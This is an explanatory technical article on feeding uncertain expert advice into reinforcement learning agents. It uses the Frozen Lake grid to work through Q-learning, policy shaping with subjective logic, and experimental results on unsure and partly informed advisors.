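# Using expert opinion to guide reinforcement learning agents

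## What counts as an expert opinion, and where can it enter reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that have led to more reward. The method's main weakness is that it takes so many attempts. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) reports that an agent may need millions of samples to learn a single video game. A person who knows the problem can often offer a judgement before the agent has tried anything. That judgement may spare the agent many failed attempts, but it may also be unreliable, and an agent that relies on bad advice can do worse than one that gets no advice.

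### Learning alone on a frozen lake

The basic terms are easiest to see in a small practice problem such as *Frozen Lake*, from Gymnasium, an open-source library of test environments. The lake is a grid of tiles. In the map below, S is the start, F is frozen ice, H is a hole and G is the goal.

```
S F F F
F H F H
F F F H
H F F G
```

The agent's state is the tile it stands on, and its four actions are to move left, down, right or up. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. Each attempt is called an episode, and on this map it ends when the agent reaches the goal, falls into a hole or has made 100 moves. By default the ice is slippery, so the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slides to one side. The examples that follow have slipping turned off.

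A policy is the agent's rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Before training, each of the four moves usually has probability 0.25 in every state. A value function gives the total reward the agent can expect from a state if it follows a given policy. Under the untrained policy, the start tile has a value of about 0.014, and the tile just left of the goal has a value of about 0.44. An action value, Q(s, a), is the total reward the agent can expect if it makes move a in state s and then follows the policy. From the tile just left of the goal, moving right has a value of 1, while moving up has a value of only about 0.14.

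The agent has to estimate these numbers from experience. In Q-learning, one of the standard methods, it keeps a table of Q-values and corrects an entry after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the moves a′ available there. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and the discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Both are between 0 and 1. If the table starts at zero, the bracket stays 0 and nothing changes as long as every reward is 0. Falling into a hole gives the same reward as stepping on ice, so the agent can fall into the same hole repeatedly without changing any of its estimates. Learning starts when the agent first reaches the goal. Only the last move gets credit at first, and later visits spread that credit back towards the start tile by tile.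 Basic policy-gradient methods, which adjust the action probabilities directly, have the same problem because they scale each adjustment by the reward collected.

Until that first success, the agent moves at random. On the small map, a random agent reaches the goal in about one episode in 72, which is tolerable, but success is much rarer on larger maps. In *Foundations for Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, David and Dagenais used a 12×12 map with holes on a fifth of the tiles. Over 30 runs of 10,000 episodes each, their random agent averaged 0.033 goals per run, or one success in 300,000 episodes. A learning agent without advice averaged 698 goals per run. That average can hide a wide spread, because an agent that succeeds early by luck keeps reaching the goal, while one that doesn't ends the run with nothing.

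Exploration means trying actions whose value the agent does not yet know, for instance by making a random move a small fraction of the time and the best-looking move otherwise. Regret is the reward an agent loses over the whole of learning compared with acting optimally from the start. A perfect agent on the 12×12 lake would reach the goal in all 10,000 episodes, so the unadvised agent's regret was about 9,300. Good advice reduces regret mainly by helping the agent reach its first successes sooner.

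### Opinions, evidence, demonstrations and commands

Panels that write medical treatment guidelines draw on both evidence and opinion, so medicine has had to separate the two carefully. *Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines*, by Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman, defines evidence as facts, actual or asserted, that someone intends to use to support a conclusion. An opinion is a view or judgement that need not rest on facts. A surgeon who reports operating on 100 patients with prostate cancer, none of whom died of it, is giving evidence. Saying that the operation works is an opinion, even if the surgeon bases it on those 100 patients.

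In practice, people use the term more loosely than this. In *The Semmelweis Framework*, Nagavci, Andrews and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that 66% of guideline organisations use expert opinion, mainly where evidence is lacking, and add that the organisations mean markedly different things by it. Their own definition, drawn from 98 manuals, even includes indirect and very low-quality evidence.

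A narrower distinction between opinion and evidence is more useful for a learning agent. An opinion is a judgement, held with some uncertainty, that no data from the task yet support. Evidence is observed outcomes, such as the rewards from the agent's own trials. An advisor who has crossed many other lakes probably gives better advice, but it still counts as opinion because the agent has not seen those crossings and cannot check them.

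A demonstration differs from both because the teacher has to perform the task. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, distinguish advice from demonstration on this basis, defining advice as anything a teacher can communicate without performing the task. The distinction matters when the task is hard for people, since a trainer who could not fly a simulated helicopter may still see that it is about to crash. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent learned only from people's approval and disapproval, then outperformed those people at the task.

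A command such as "turn right" also differs from an opinion such as "that cell is probably bad" because it can only be obeyed or disobeyed, not proved false. The command may well be based on an opinion, but it leaves out the "probably", which is the agent's best clue about how much weight to give the remark.

### Forms of advice

The idea of instructing a learning machine in words is about as old as the field. Najar and Chetouani trace it to Alan Turing, who in 1950 imagined teaching a machine as one teaches a child, by pointing things out and naming them. In 1959 John McCarthy described an "Advice Taker", a program that would learn by being told. Around 1980 Hayes-Roth and colleagues broke the process into steps: get the advice, convert it into an internal form, make that form usable, merge it with what the program already knows, and judge the value of the advice. Their advice, for a card-playing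 program, consisted of hand-written logical expressions. Maclin and Shavlik brought the idea into reinforcement learning in 1996 with their system RATLE. A person wrote if-then rules and simple loops, and RATLE built them into the neural network that estimated the agent's Q-values, as a starting point for further learning.

Najar and Chetouani sort advice by how it reaches the agent. General advice contains all the information the agent needs, and the teacher can give it before learning starts. Contextual advice depends on the state in which the teacher gives it, so the agent has to infer part of the meaning from that state.

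| Form of advice | When the teacher gives it | An example on the lake |
|---|---|---|
| General constraint | Before learning | "Tiles next to holes are risky" |
| General instruction | Before learning | "If there is a hole to the right, go down" |
| Guidance | Before a move | "Try right or down" |
| Contextual instruction | Before a move | "Go down" |
| Evaluative feedback | After a move | "Bad move" |
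| Corrective feedback | After a move | "You should have gone right" |

A teacher who writes general rules has no more work to do once learning begins, but writing them requires knowledge of the task, its surroundings and what the agent can sense. Contextual instructions are easier to give, but the agent can misread them more easily. An agent told to "go down", for example, cannot tell from the instruction which feature of the tile made it good advice. Feedback is the easiest to build, since two buttons are enough, but the agent has to find the right move itself. Thomaz and Breazeal found that teachers with only a feedback button also used it to hint at future moves, which the agent misinterpreted as judgments of past ones. Performance improved when the teachers got a separate channel for guidance.

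The remark "that cell is probably bad" is general advice by the survey's definition, because it specifies the cell and can be given before the first episode. Yet David and Dagenais, whose experiments depend on such remarks, classify their method as guidance. The timing matters more than the label, because an opinion given before the first episode can affect the long period in which the agent has no rewards to learn from.

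### Unsure, partly informed, wrong

Advisors can fall short in at least three ways, which are easy to confuse. An unsure advisor only suspects that a tile is a hole. A partly informed advisor knows only some of the lake. David and Dagenais give the examples of someone who is surest about nearby tiles and someone who can recognise holes but not the goal. A wrong advisor says that a safe tile is a hole.

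An advisor's faults can occur separately. Someone can be entirely sure and still wrong, or hesitant and right every time. Stated uncertainty is therefore measured separately from advice accuracy. Stated uncertainty is how unsure the advisor claims or is assumed to be, and advice accuracy is the share of the advice that is right. A third quantity, the advice quota, reflects partial knowledge and is the share of states about which the advisor may speak. However, if the advisor guesses about unfamiliar tiles, partial knowledge leads to wrong advice.

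A single probability cannot distinguish an advisor who knows nothing from one who has found the odds to be even. Dagenais and David (2024), in *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an advisor with no knowledge of a tile can do no better than give a probability of 0.5 that it is good. An advisor who has studied the tile and found the odds even would give the same number, though the agent ought to treat the two opinions differently. Dagenais and David also report that most methods for learning from people assume the human input is useful and correct.

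Some errors also do more harm than others, although advice accuracy counts each as one mistake. On the small map, one of the goal's two neighbours is a hole, so every successful route crosses the tile to the goal's left. An advisor who calls that tile bad pushes the agent away from the only way to reach the goal. Calling the top right corner bad does no harm, because it is a dead end.

### Four places where advice can enter

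A reinforcement learner turns rewards into values, values into a policy, and the policy into a decision, though some methods skip the values. Najar and Chetouani use this chain to classify ways to incorporate advice, since an advisor's remark can change any of the four stages. Suppose the advisor says "that cell is probably bad" about the hole in the second row and second column, and the agent is on the tile directly above it.

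Reward shaping turns the expert's remark into a reward, Rʰ, and adds it to the environment's reward, R, so that R′ = R + Rʰ. The agent might now receive −0.5 for entering the hole. This distinguishes the hole from ordinary ice, which the original rewards do not. But the agent has to fall in to receive the penalty, and because a Q-table keeps a separate entry for each tile and move, the agent learns nothing about entering from the left when it falls in from above.

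When expert opinion enters through the reward, rewarding good behavior is riskier than penalizing bad behavior. If the advisor gives 0.1 for each visit to a "good" tile, an agent that steps on and off it for 100 moves collects close to 5, compared with 1 for reaching the goal. Researchers call such loops positive circuits. A theorem on safe reward shaping defines a class of extra rewards that cannot create them.

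Value shaping changes the estimated value of an action. One version adds a weighted term, Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a), where Ĥ is a model of the human's verdicts and the weight β shrinks over time. The remark could lower the value of "down" from 0 to −0.3 before the first episode, and do the same for the three other moves that lead into the cell, so the agent doesn't have to fall in to learn to avoid it. But a Q-value forecasts future reward, which the verdict "bad" doesn't do. If the designer just writes −0.3 into the table and the agent does fall in, it receives 0 and the Q-learning rule raises the estimate back towards 0, which weakens the warning even though the fall confirmed it.

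Policy shaping changes the action probabilities directly. In David and Dagenais's worked example, a remark of this kind from a fairly unsure advisor lowers the probability of moving into the hole from 0.25 to 0.16 and raises that of each of the other three moves to 0.28. They calculate these numbers with subjective logic, which represents belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately. An earlier method by Griffith and colleagues starts from the advisor's assumed accuracy instead. By Zhang and colleagues' formula for this method, if a trainer who is right four times in five calls a move wrong once, that move scores 0.2, while a move nobody has judged scores 0.5. Multiplying the untrained policy's probabilities by these scores and rescaling them lowers the probability of the judged move from 0.25 to about 0.12. With either method, the agent may still try the move, and later rewards can overturn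 the advice.

Decision biasing changes only which action the agent takes at the current step, leaving its rewards, values and policy unchanged. When the agent is next to the suspect cell, the program withholds "down" and the agent picks from the other three moves. It learns only from the result of the move it makes. If the advice stops, the policy still gives "down" whatever probability it had. If the advisor is wrong and a move is withheld every time, the agent never collects the evidence that would reveal the mistake.

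*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds the expert's actions to the agent's store of past experience and scores them with the same reward function as the agent's own. The researchers decided against marking every expert action as highly rewarded because that assumes a perfect expert, and they wanted the agent to be able to outperform theirs.

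Najar and Chetouani conclude that policy shaping has generally performed better than the alternatives. They draw on work by Knox and Stone, who compared eight ways of combining human feedback with ordinary rewards. Methods did better the more directly they affected the choice of action, and worse the more they altered the updates to the Q-values. Those comparisons used evaluative feedback on moves the agent had already made. Najar and Chetouani note that some of the methods have never been tried with other forms of advice, so applying the ranking to an opinion given before the first episode requires some extrapolation.

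## How is an uncertain opinion turned into a change in the agent's policy?

In David and Dagenais's example, the remark "that cell is probably bad" lowers the probability of moving into the hole from 0.25 to 0.16. The word "probably" determines the size of the drop. The program turns the advisor's score into an opinion with an explicit amount of uncertainty, combines that opinion with the policy, and converts the result back into probabilities. Working through the arithmetic by hand reveals several consequences that the articles on the method do not mention.

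### An opinion as four numbers

The method rests on subjective logic, a calculus for reasoning with probabilities that are themselves uncertain. Jøsang (2013), in *Subjective Logic*, introduces it with two events to which someone might give a probability of 0.5: a fair coin landing heads, and the existence of life on a planet in some particular solar system. For the coin, the number rests on good knowledge of coins. For the planet, it is close to a guess. Subjective logic describes an opinion about a statement, such as "this tile is good", with four numbers between 0 and 1:

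- belief, b: the weight in favour of the statement
- disbelief, d: the weight against it
- uncertainty, u: the weight committed to neither side
- base rate, a: the probability the statement would have if the person had no opinion at all

The first three always add up to 1. A formula turns the opinion back into an ordinary probability, called the projected probability:

b + d + u = 1

P = b + au

The less the expert knows, the more the projected probability depends on the base rate. In Jøsang's example, a doctor knows nothing yet about a stranger who walks into a clinic, so the uncertainty u is 1 and the projected probability of an infection is its rate in the population.

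A longer example from Jøsang shows that a probability alone can hide a lack of evidence. An intelligence analyst has seen another country move troops and wants to estimate its plans. "No aggression" is the most likely plan, with a probability of 0.54. But the analyst's belief in it is 0, and the whole 0.54 comes from multiplying a high base rate (0.70) by high uncertainty (0.77). The only positive evidence is for minor operations or an invasion.

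Jøsang calls an opinion with u = 0 "dogmatic" because justifying it would take an infinite amount of evidence.

### From a score to an opinion

The advisor's part is to score cells from −2 (bad) to +2 (good). A hole gets −2 and the goal gets +2. The advisor could also state a value for u, but people find that number hard to give, so Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, recommend computing it from the distance between the advisor and the cell:

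u = (δ / δmax) × umax

Here δ is the distance, δmax is the largest possible distance and umax is the highest uncertainty allowed. On the lake, distance means the number of rows plus the number of columns between two tiles. Suppose the advisor stands in the bottom left corner of the small map and umax is 1. The top right corner is six steps away, so u = 1 there. The hole in the second row and second column is three steps away, as is the goal, so both get u = 0.5. The hole at the right end of the second row is five steps away and gets u = 0.83.

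A designer who thinks the advisor's knowledge covers a shorter distance can add a threshold, τ, so that u reaches its maximum at a fraction τ of the largest distance. With τ = 0.5, the advisor in the corner would have u = 1 for everything three or more steps away, and the remarks about the nearer hole and the goal would have no effect.

The formula uses distance as a proxy for knowledge. The method is intended for software and systems design, where chains of small automatic edits transform a model of a product, and the "distant" advisor might be a mechanical engineer asked to judge an electromechanical design. The proxy is crude because an advisor who once fell into a hole on the far side of the lake knows exactly where it is, yet the formula gives that knowledge almost no weight. In most of their experiments, David and Dagenais did not use the formula and instead gave all of an advisor's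 remarks the same u, which they varied from 0 to 0.8 in steps of 0.2.

Once u is fixed, the program divides the remaining weight, 1 − u, between belief and disbelief according to the score:

b = (j − 1)/(n − 1) × (1 − u)

d = (n − j)/(n − 1) × (1 − u)

Here n is the number of scores on the scale (5), and j is the position of the advisor's score, counting up from the worst. A score of −2 puts all the remaining weight on disbelief, +2 puts it all on belief, and −1 splits it three to one in favour of disbelief. The base rate is one divided by the number of moves available, so a = 0.25 on the lake.

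Written as (b, d, u, a), the remark about the nearer hole becomes (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25), and the remark about the goal becomes (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.25). The advisor also rates the top right corner −1 because of the hole beneath it. At u = 1, no weight is left for b or d, so the opinion is (0, 0, 1, 0.25) whatever the advisor said.

### Fusing the opinion with the policy

The program next rewrites the policy in the same form, turning each probability p into the opinion (p, 1 − p, 0, p). Each move in the untrained policy therefore becomes (0.25, 0.75, 0, 0.25). The program then looks up the moves that lead into the scored cell from neighbouring cells. The nearer hole has four such moves: down from above, up from below, right from the left and left from the right.

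David and Dagenais define a neighbour as any tile from which some move leads to the scored tile. An agent that tries to walk off the map stays where it is, so on a literal reading, a tile at the edge is its own neighbour. A good score for that tile would then make the agent more likely to try to walk off the map.

Fusion means combining two opinions into one. Subjective logic has several formulas for it, and this method uses one called belief constraint fusion. With subscript 1 for the advisor and 2 for the policy, it begins with two quantities:

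Harmony = b₁u₂ + b₂u₁ + b₁b₂

Conflict = b₁d₂ + b₂d₁

Harmony adds up the combinations in which at least one side is in favour and neither is against. Conflict adds up those in which one side is in favour and the other against. The formula throws the conflict away and rescales what is left:

b = Harmony / (1 − Conflict)

u = u₁u₂ / (1 − Conflict)

d = 1 − b − u

For the move down into the hole, Harmony is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and Conflict is also 0.125, so the fused belief is 0.125/0.875, or 0.143. The fused uncertainty is 0, so the projected probability is also 0.143. The four moves on that tile now have probabilities of 0.25, 0.143, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to only 0.893. The program normalises them by dividing each by the total, which gives 0.16 for the move into the hole and 0.28 for each of the others.

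The same steps raise the probability of moving onto the goal. From the tile to its left, Harmony is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.25 and Conflict is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The probability of moving right rises from 0.25 to 0.25/0.625 = 0.40. The four probabilities now add up to 1.15, so normalising lowers the probability of moving right to about 0.35 and each of the others to about 0.22.

Training then starts from the shaped policy. A basic policy-gradient learner does not update its policy after a fall into the hole, because the fall brings no reward. The expert's warning about the hole therefore remains in the policy, whereas a warning written into a Q-table would be lost.

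### The same calculation in terms of odds

Because the program always enters the policy with u₂ = 0, the fusion formulas collapse into something much simpler. Let p be the move's current probability and let b, d and u describe the advisor's opinion. Harmony becomes p(b + u), which equals p(1 − d). The denominator, 1 − Conflict, becomes p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − b). Writing p′ for the fused probability, and dividing it by 1 − p′, gives

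p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × (1 − d)/(1 − b)

The left-hand side is the odds of the move, meaning the probability of making it divided by the probability of not making it. So the method multiplies the move's odds by (1 − d)/(1 − b). The numerator is the highest probability that the tile is good, given the opinion, and the denominator is the highest probability that it is bad.

At the ends of the scale, a score of −2 multiplies the odds by u, and a score of +2 divides them by u. An untrained policy's odds are 1 to 3, so a score of −2 for the hole at u = 0.5 lowers them to 1 to 6, a probability of 0.143. The table gives the result of one remark on an untrained policy.

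| u | Score −2, fused | Score −2, normalised | Score +2, fused | Score +2, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An opinion's effect can also be expressed as a trainer's accuracy, which Griffith and colleagues' method takes as an assumption. A −2 at u = 0.5 changes the untrained policy as much as the verdict "wrong" from a trainer who is right 71% of the time. The equivalent accuracy is 87.5% at u = 0.2 and 58% at u = 0.8. The method does not check whether the advisor is that accurate.

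The base rate a doesn't affect the policy, because it enters a probability only through the product au, and the fused opinion always has u = 0. Whether a remark raises or lowers the move's probability depends only on whether b is larger than d.

For an advisor at u = 0.8 and a base rate of a = 0.25, the formula P = b + au gives probabilities from 0.20 for the most negative opinion to 0.40 for the most positive. An earlier description of the method by the same researchers gives the range as 0.4 to 0.6, but this is an arithmetical slip, since that range would need a base rate of 0.5. The agent's own probabilities vary less, from 0.22 to 0.28, because they are normalised.

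Normalising always undoes part of what fusion did, because the program treats each move as a separate yes-or-no question and then scales the four resulting probabilities to add up to 1. This weakens approval more than disapproval. An advisor who is completely certain that a tile is good can raise the probability of an untrained move only to 0.57, while one who is completely certain that the tile is bad can cut it to 0.

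When an advisor criticises two neighbouring cells, normalising can reverse the effect of one of the warnings. For example, on the tile between the two holes in the second row, fusion lowers the probability of moving left to 0.143 and that of moving right, about which the advisor is less sure, to 0.217. The probabilities of the four moves now add up to 0.860, and dividing by that total raises the probability of moving right to 0.253. The agent is now slightly more likely than before to step into a cell that the advisor has called a hole.

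Multinomial opinions, which Jøsang also defines, would avoid the problem. They spread belief over several alternatives, with a single amount of uncertainty for the whole set, so an opinion about all four moves would add up to 1 without a separate correction. Multiplying the move's probability by (1 − d)/(1 − b) and rescaling once would also work, and would give the move into the hole a probability of 0.143 in the worked example.

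### "I don't know" and "fifty-fifty"

An opinion with equal belief and disbelief (b = d) leaves the policy unchanged, whatever its uncertainty. This includes every score of 0. Part of the case for subjective logic was that it distinguishes ignorance (b = 0, d = 0, u = 1) from a firm fifty-fifty (b = 0.5, d = 0.5, u = 0), but the multiplier is 1 for both, calculated as 1/1 for ignorance and 0.5/0.5 for the fifty-fifty.

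For a single remark before training, this may not matter much, since neither advisor has told the agent which way to go. The loss is clearer when a second advisor calls the tile a hole, with u = 0.5. This second opinion should carry its full weight if the first advisor knew nothing, but probably less if the first had examined the tile carefully. The program multiplies the odds by 0.5 in both cases.

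The same compression affects the scores. An advisor who is certain that a tile is mildly bad (−1 at u = 0) multiplies the odds by one third, and so does an advisor who gives the worst possible score but is a third uncertain (−2 at u = 0.33). The agent therefore behaves identically whether the advisor has described a slightly bad tile or a probable disaster. The score is ambiguous even before fusion, because the conversion formula treats "mildly bad" as "25% likely to be good".

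This happens because the program enters the policy's probabilities with u = 0, however long the agent has trained. Before training, the 0.25 for each move rests on no experience, yet u = 0 makes it what Jøsang calls a dogmatic opinion, one with infinite evidence behind it. Jøsang warns against reading ordinary probabilities this way, because they have no place to record uncertainty even when it exists. As a result, the advisor's multiplier is the same whether the current probability comes from 10,000 episodes or from none.

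Entering the untrained policy as pure uncertainty, (0, 0, 1, 0.25), would give the same starting probability of 0.25 and restore the distinction. Fusion would then return the advisor's opinion unchanged, so "I don't know" would leave the move at 0.25, while a firm fifty-fifty would raise it to 0.50 before normalising. David and Dagenais report no experiments with this variant. It also seems strange to double a move's probability when the advisor rates the tile no better than even.

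Jøsang defines fusion for two opinions about the same question, but the advisor's opinion is about whether a tile is good, while the policy specifies how often the agent makes a move.

The choice of fusion formula also matters. Dagenais and David chose belief constraint fusion, reasoning that the agent and the advisor form their opinions separately and will not compromise. Jøsang recommends it for the narrower purpose of merging the preferences of parties who have already made up their minds and need to settle on one choice. He says this must not be confused with pooling evidence to find out what is true.

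If the advisor uses the score to express a preference, treating ignorance and even odds alike is defensible, since neither favours a side. The formula suits the task less well if the advisor uses the score to report knowledge about the ice, as the advisor on the lake does. Four equal probabilities are also a strange example of an opinion held with certainty.

Still, the researchers could not simply have used one of Jøsang's formulas for combining evidence instead. Cumulative fusion adds up independent observations, and averaging fusion takes the mean of overlapping ones. When only one of two opinions is certain (u = 0), both formulas return that opinion unchanged. Because the policy was entered at u = 0, advice with any uncertainty would have had no effect. Using either formula would therefore also require giving the policy some uncertainty.

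### Certain and repeated opinions

A score of −2 at u = 0 multiplies the move's odds by 0, so its probability becomes 0. No later advisor with any doubt can reverse this, because their multiplier is finite and leaves the odds at 0. If a later advisor is completely certain of the opposite, Conflict equals 1 and the formula divides by zero.

A detail of the program determines whether the agent can recover the move through its own experience. David and Dagenais use a discrete policy-gradient method, in which a table holds a preference for each move in each state and the softmax function converts these preferences into probabilities. Softmax gives a move a probability of exactly 0 only if its preference is minus infinity. After an episode with total reward G, the textbook rule adds αG(1 − π) to the preference of the move the agent made and subtracts αGπ′ from the preference of each alternative.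 Here α is the learning rate, π is the probability of the move the agent made, and π′ is the probability of the alternative.

A move with probability 0 always stays at 0, because the agent never makes the move, so it never gets the addition, and the subtraction is also 0. If the program replaced the 0 with a small positive number when writing the shaped policy back into the table, the agent could eventually try the move and learn from it. David and Dagenais's article does not specify how the program stores a zero.

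The danger arises only at complete certainty (u = 0). At u = 0.01, the move would keep a probability of about 0.004, so the agent would try it about once in every 230 visits to the tile. David and Dagenais's formal definition of distance-based uncertainty requires u to be greater than 0, but one of the five levels in their experiments is u = 0, and the distance formula gives 0 for the advisor's own tile. Complete certainty does no harm when the advisor is right. But on the small map, an advisor who mistakenly gave the tile to the left of the goal a −2 with u = 0 would block the only route to the goal.

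Repeating an opinion increases its effect on the policy. If the program fuses the remark about the hole a second time, it halves the odds again, and the move's probability falls from 0.16 to about 0.09 after normalising. That is reasonable if two people inspected the cell separately. If they both read the same old map, or one heard about the hole from the other, the second remark adds no information, but the program still halves the odds.

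Jøsang's other fusion formulas are meant to handle this difference. The table shows the result when each combines the opinion b = 0, d = 0.5, u = 0.5 with an identical copy.

| Formula | Fused disbelief | Fused uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Belief constraint fusion | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Cumulative fusion | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Averaging fusion | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Only averaging fusion leaves an opinion unchanged when it is repeated. If several advisors share their sources, a designer could average their opinions first and fuse the result with the policy once. Deciding when this is appropriate would require knowing where the advisors got their information.

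### Other ways to represent an unsure advisor

David and Dagenais chose subjective logic because they judged it the only formalism, among those they compared, that does well on all four of their requirements. The formalism should be able to express "I don't know" and "I'm unsure". It should keep belief and uncertainty separate, so that one can change without the other. It should convert naturally into probabilities, since a policy consists of them. It should also combine several advisors' opinions into another opinion of the same kind, even when the advisors disagree.

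Imprecise probability gives a range instead of a single number. David and Dagenais accept that a range can express uncertainty, but object that its width is ambiguous. "Between 0.2 and 0.6" might mean that the advisor is unsure, or that the advisor believes the value varies that much. This objection is fair about how people use ranges, but less so about the mathematics. If b is the bottom of the range and 1 − d is the top, then "I don't know" is 0 to 1, a firm fifty-fifty is 0.5 to 0.5, and the remark about the hole is 0 to 0.5, so the three are easy to tell apart. The range lacks a base rate, and therefore a rule for choosing a single probability.

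A Beta distribution is a curve over all the values an unknown probability could have, narrow when the value is well known and broad when it is not. David and Dagenais consider it fully compatible with probability, but they criticize it for expressing belief through the curve's mean and uncertainty through its variance. They regard this as only a partial account of ignorance, without the separation they want.

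This objection is weaker than it looks, because Jøsang shows that every opinion with some uncertainty corresponds to exactly one Beta distribution once a standard constant is fixed. For example, the opinion about the hole corresponds to the Beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 3.5, whose mean of 0.125 equals the opinion's projected probability. The two forms carry the same information, and the correspondence also lets us read u as a number of observations. Subjective logic's advantage here is practical, since few people could give the two parameters of a Beta distribution for a patch of ice.

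The two researchers also reject the remaining candidates, Bayesian probability and fuzzy logic. They say Bayesian probability has the same shortcomings as the Beta distribution. Fuzzy logic measures how true a statement is, as in "this tile is fairly dangerous", but cannot express that the speaker is only partly informed.

Dempster-Shafer theory is the closest alternative to subjective logic. It also divides an opinion into weight for, weight against and weight left uncommitted, so it can express complete or partial ignorance. David and Dagenais prefer subjective logic because Dempster-Shafer theory converts only approximately into probabilities and has a single rule for combining opinions, while subjective logic has many.

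Neither advantage affects the method as they use it. Belief constraint fusion is Dempster's rule with base rates added, as Jøsang explains, and the base rates cancel out. The fused opinion has no uncommitted weight, so converting it into a probability involves no approximation. Dempster-Shafer theory would therefore produce exactly the same policy. The choice would matter only if the policy itself included some uncertainty, because the base rate would then affect the result.

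## How much do unsure or partly informed advisors help?

When an advisor calls a tile a hole at u = 0.8, the chance that an untrained agent steps into it falls only from 0.25 to 0.22. Such a small change would not obviously matter over thousands of episodes. Dagenais and David first tested this on the frozen lake in 2024. They then rebuilt the method in a software tool for transforming engineering models, ran a second set of experiments, and reported the results in 2025. David and Dagenais gave the same figures in a longer article in July 2026, so the two later publications describe the same experiments. The 2026 article adds results for pairs of advisors, which were already in the public data for the 2025 paper, ssm-lab's *rl4mt replication package*.

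### The lake and the advisors

Both studies used a 12×12 lake. The 2024 map looked like this:

```
S F F F H H F F F F F F
F F F F H H F H H H F H
F F F F F F F H F F F F
H F F F F F F H F F F F
F F F F H F F F F H F F
F F F F F H F F F F F F
F F F H H H F H F F F F
F H F H F F F F F F F F
F F F H F F F F F F F F
F H F F H F H F F F F F
F H F F H F F F F F F F
F F F F F F F F F F H G
```

The shortest routes take 22 moves. They all enter the goal from above, because the tile to its left is a hole.

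One advisor was an "oracle", a program that knows the whole map and scores tiles by fixed rules. It gives a hole −2 and the goal +2. A safe tile gets +1 if it touches no holes, 0 if it touches one and −1 if it touches more. Apart from the goal's score, these scores reflect only how safe the tiles are, so the agent still has to find its own route. The oracle gave advice on either all 144 tiles (a 100% advice quota) or only the holes and the goal (a 20% quota).

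The other single advisor, one of the two researchers, also knew the whole map. This person chose which tiles to score, either 10% of them (about 14) or 5% (about 7). In every setting, the program fused the advice into the policy once, before the first episode, and the researchers averaged the results of 30 runs of 10,000 episodes each.

### One advisor at five levels of uncertainty

The table shows how many times the agent reached the goal on average, as reported in David and Dagenais (2026). Without advice, the agent averaged 698.

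| u | Oracle, 100% quota | Oracle, 20% quota | Human, 10% quota | Human, 5% quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 9,915 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 9,686 | 8,949 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 7,974 | 5,216 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 5,094 | 2,178 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,503 | 524 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

With fully certain advice, the agent learned almost immediately. The agent advised by an oracle that scored only the holes and the goal fell 85 short of the 10,000 possible successes. About seven pieces of advice from a person raised the average number of successes from 698 to 8,051.

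Advisors' uncertainty made their advice much less useful, because small risks accumulate along a route. One of the shortest routes across the 2024 map passes eight tiles that each touch one hole. Suppose an untrained agent makes one move from each of these tiles. Without advice, its chance of avoiding all eight holes is 0.75 to the eighth power, or about 10%. Warnings about the holes raise that chance to 14% at u = 0.8, 31% at u = 0.4 and 53% at u = 0.2. At u = 0 it is 100%, because fusion sets the probability of each fatal move to zero. A real untrained agent wanders and passes many more such tiles, so the differences in its chance of a first success are even larger.

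The same arithmetic helps explain when a bigger advice quota is useful. At u = 0, scoring the other 116 tiles added nothing, since the agent already avoided every hole. At u = 0.6, scoring them more than doubled the average, from 2,178 to 5,094. The extra scores make open ice more attractive than tiles beside holes, so the agent is less often where it could fall in.

David and Dagenais draw nearly the opposite lesson for human advisors. They found no significant difference between the 10% and 5% quotas at u = 0.6 and above, and recommend that unsure advisors give less advice. The lack of a significant difference in 30 runs is weak evidence for that recommendation. The larger quota averaged 3,489 against 2,247 at u = 0.6, and 1,908 against 629 at u = 0.8 in the 2024 experiments. These figures suggest that unsure advisors should give more advice, as long as it is correct.

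The human with a 10% quota made half as many remarks as the oracle with a 20% quota, yet had the higher average at three of the five levels of uncertainty. In 2024, the human had the higher average at four of the five. Dagenais and David attribute this to human creativity. A simpler explanation is that the human could look at the whole map and comment on the places where the agent was likely to need advice. The oracle used some of its remarks on holes far from any sensible route, such as the pair near the bottom left corner. The human could also praise safe tiles along a good route, while the 20% oracle could praise only the goal.

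In these runs, a person with a 5% quota knows the whole lake and picks the seven most useful pieces of advice to give. An advisor who knew only seven tiles, and couldn't choose which, would probably help much less.

### Early help and later harm

The advised agent did worse than the unadvised one in one setting, the 20% oracle at u = 0.8, where it averaged 524 goals against 698. It began collecting rewards earlier than the unadvised agent, but at about episode 4,500 its total levelled off while the unadvised agent's kept rising. It recovered towards the end but did not catch up. David and Dagenais conclude that a modest amount of very uncertain synthetic advice may help an agent early in learning and hinder it later.

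If that is right, a designer who used early opinions and checked progress at episode 2,000 would see only the benefit. One possible explanation is that an early success by a poor route teaches habits that are hard to unlearn, because a success strengthens every move the agent made on the way. But the researchers did not test this, and unadvised agents can pick up bad habits in the same way.

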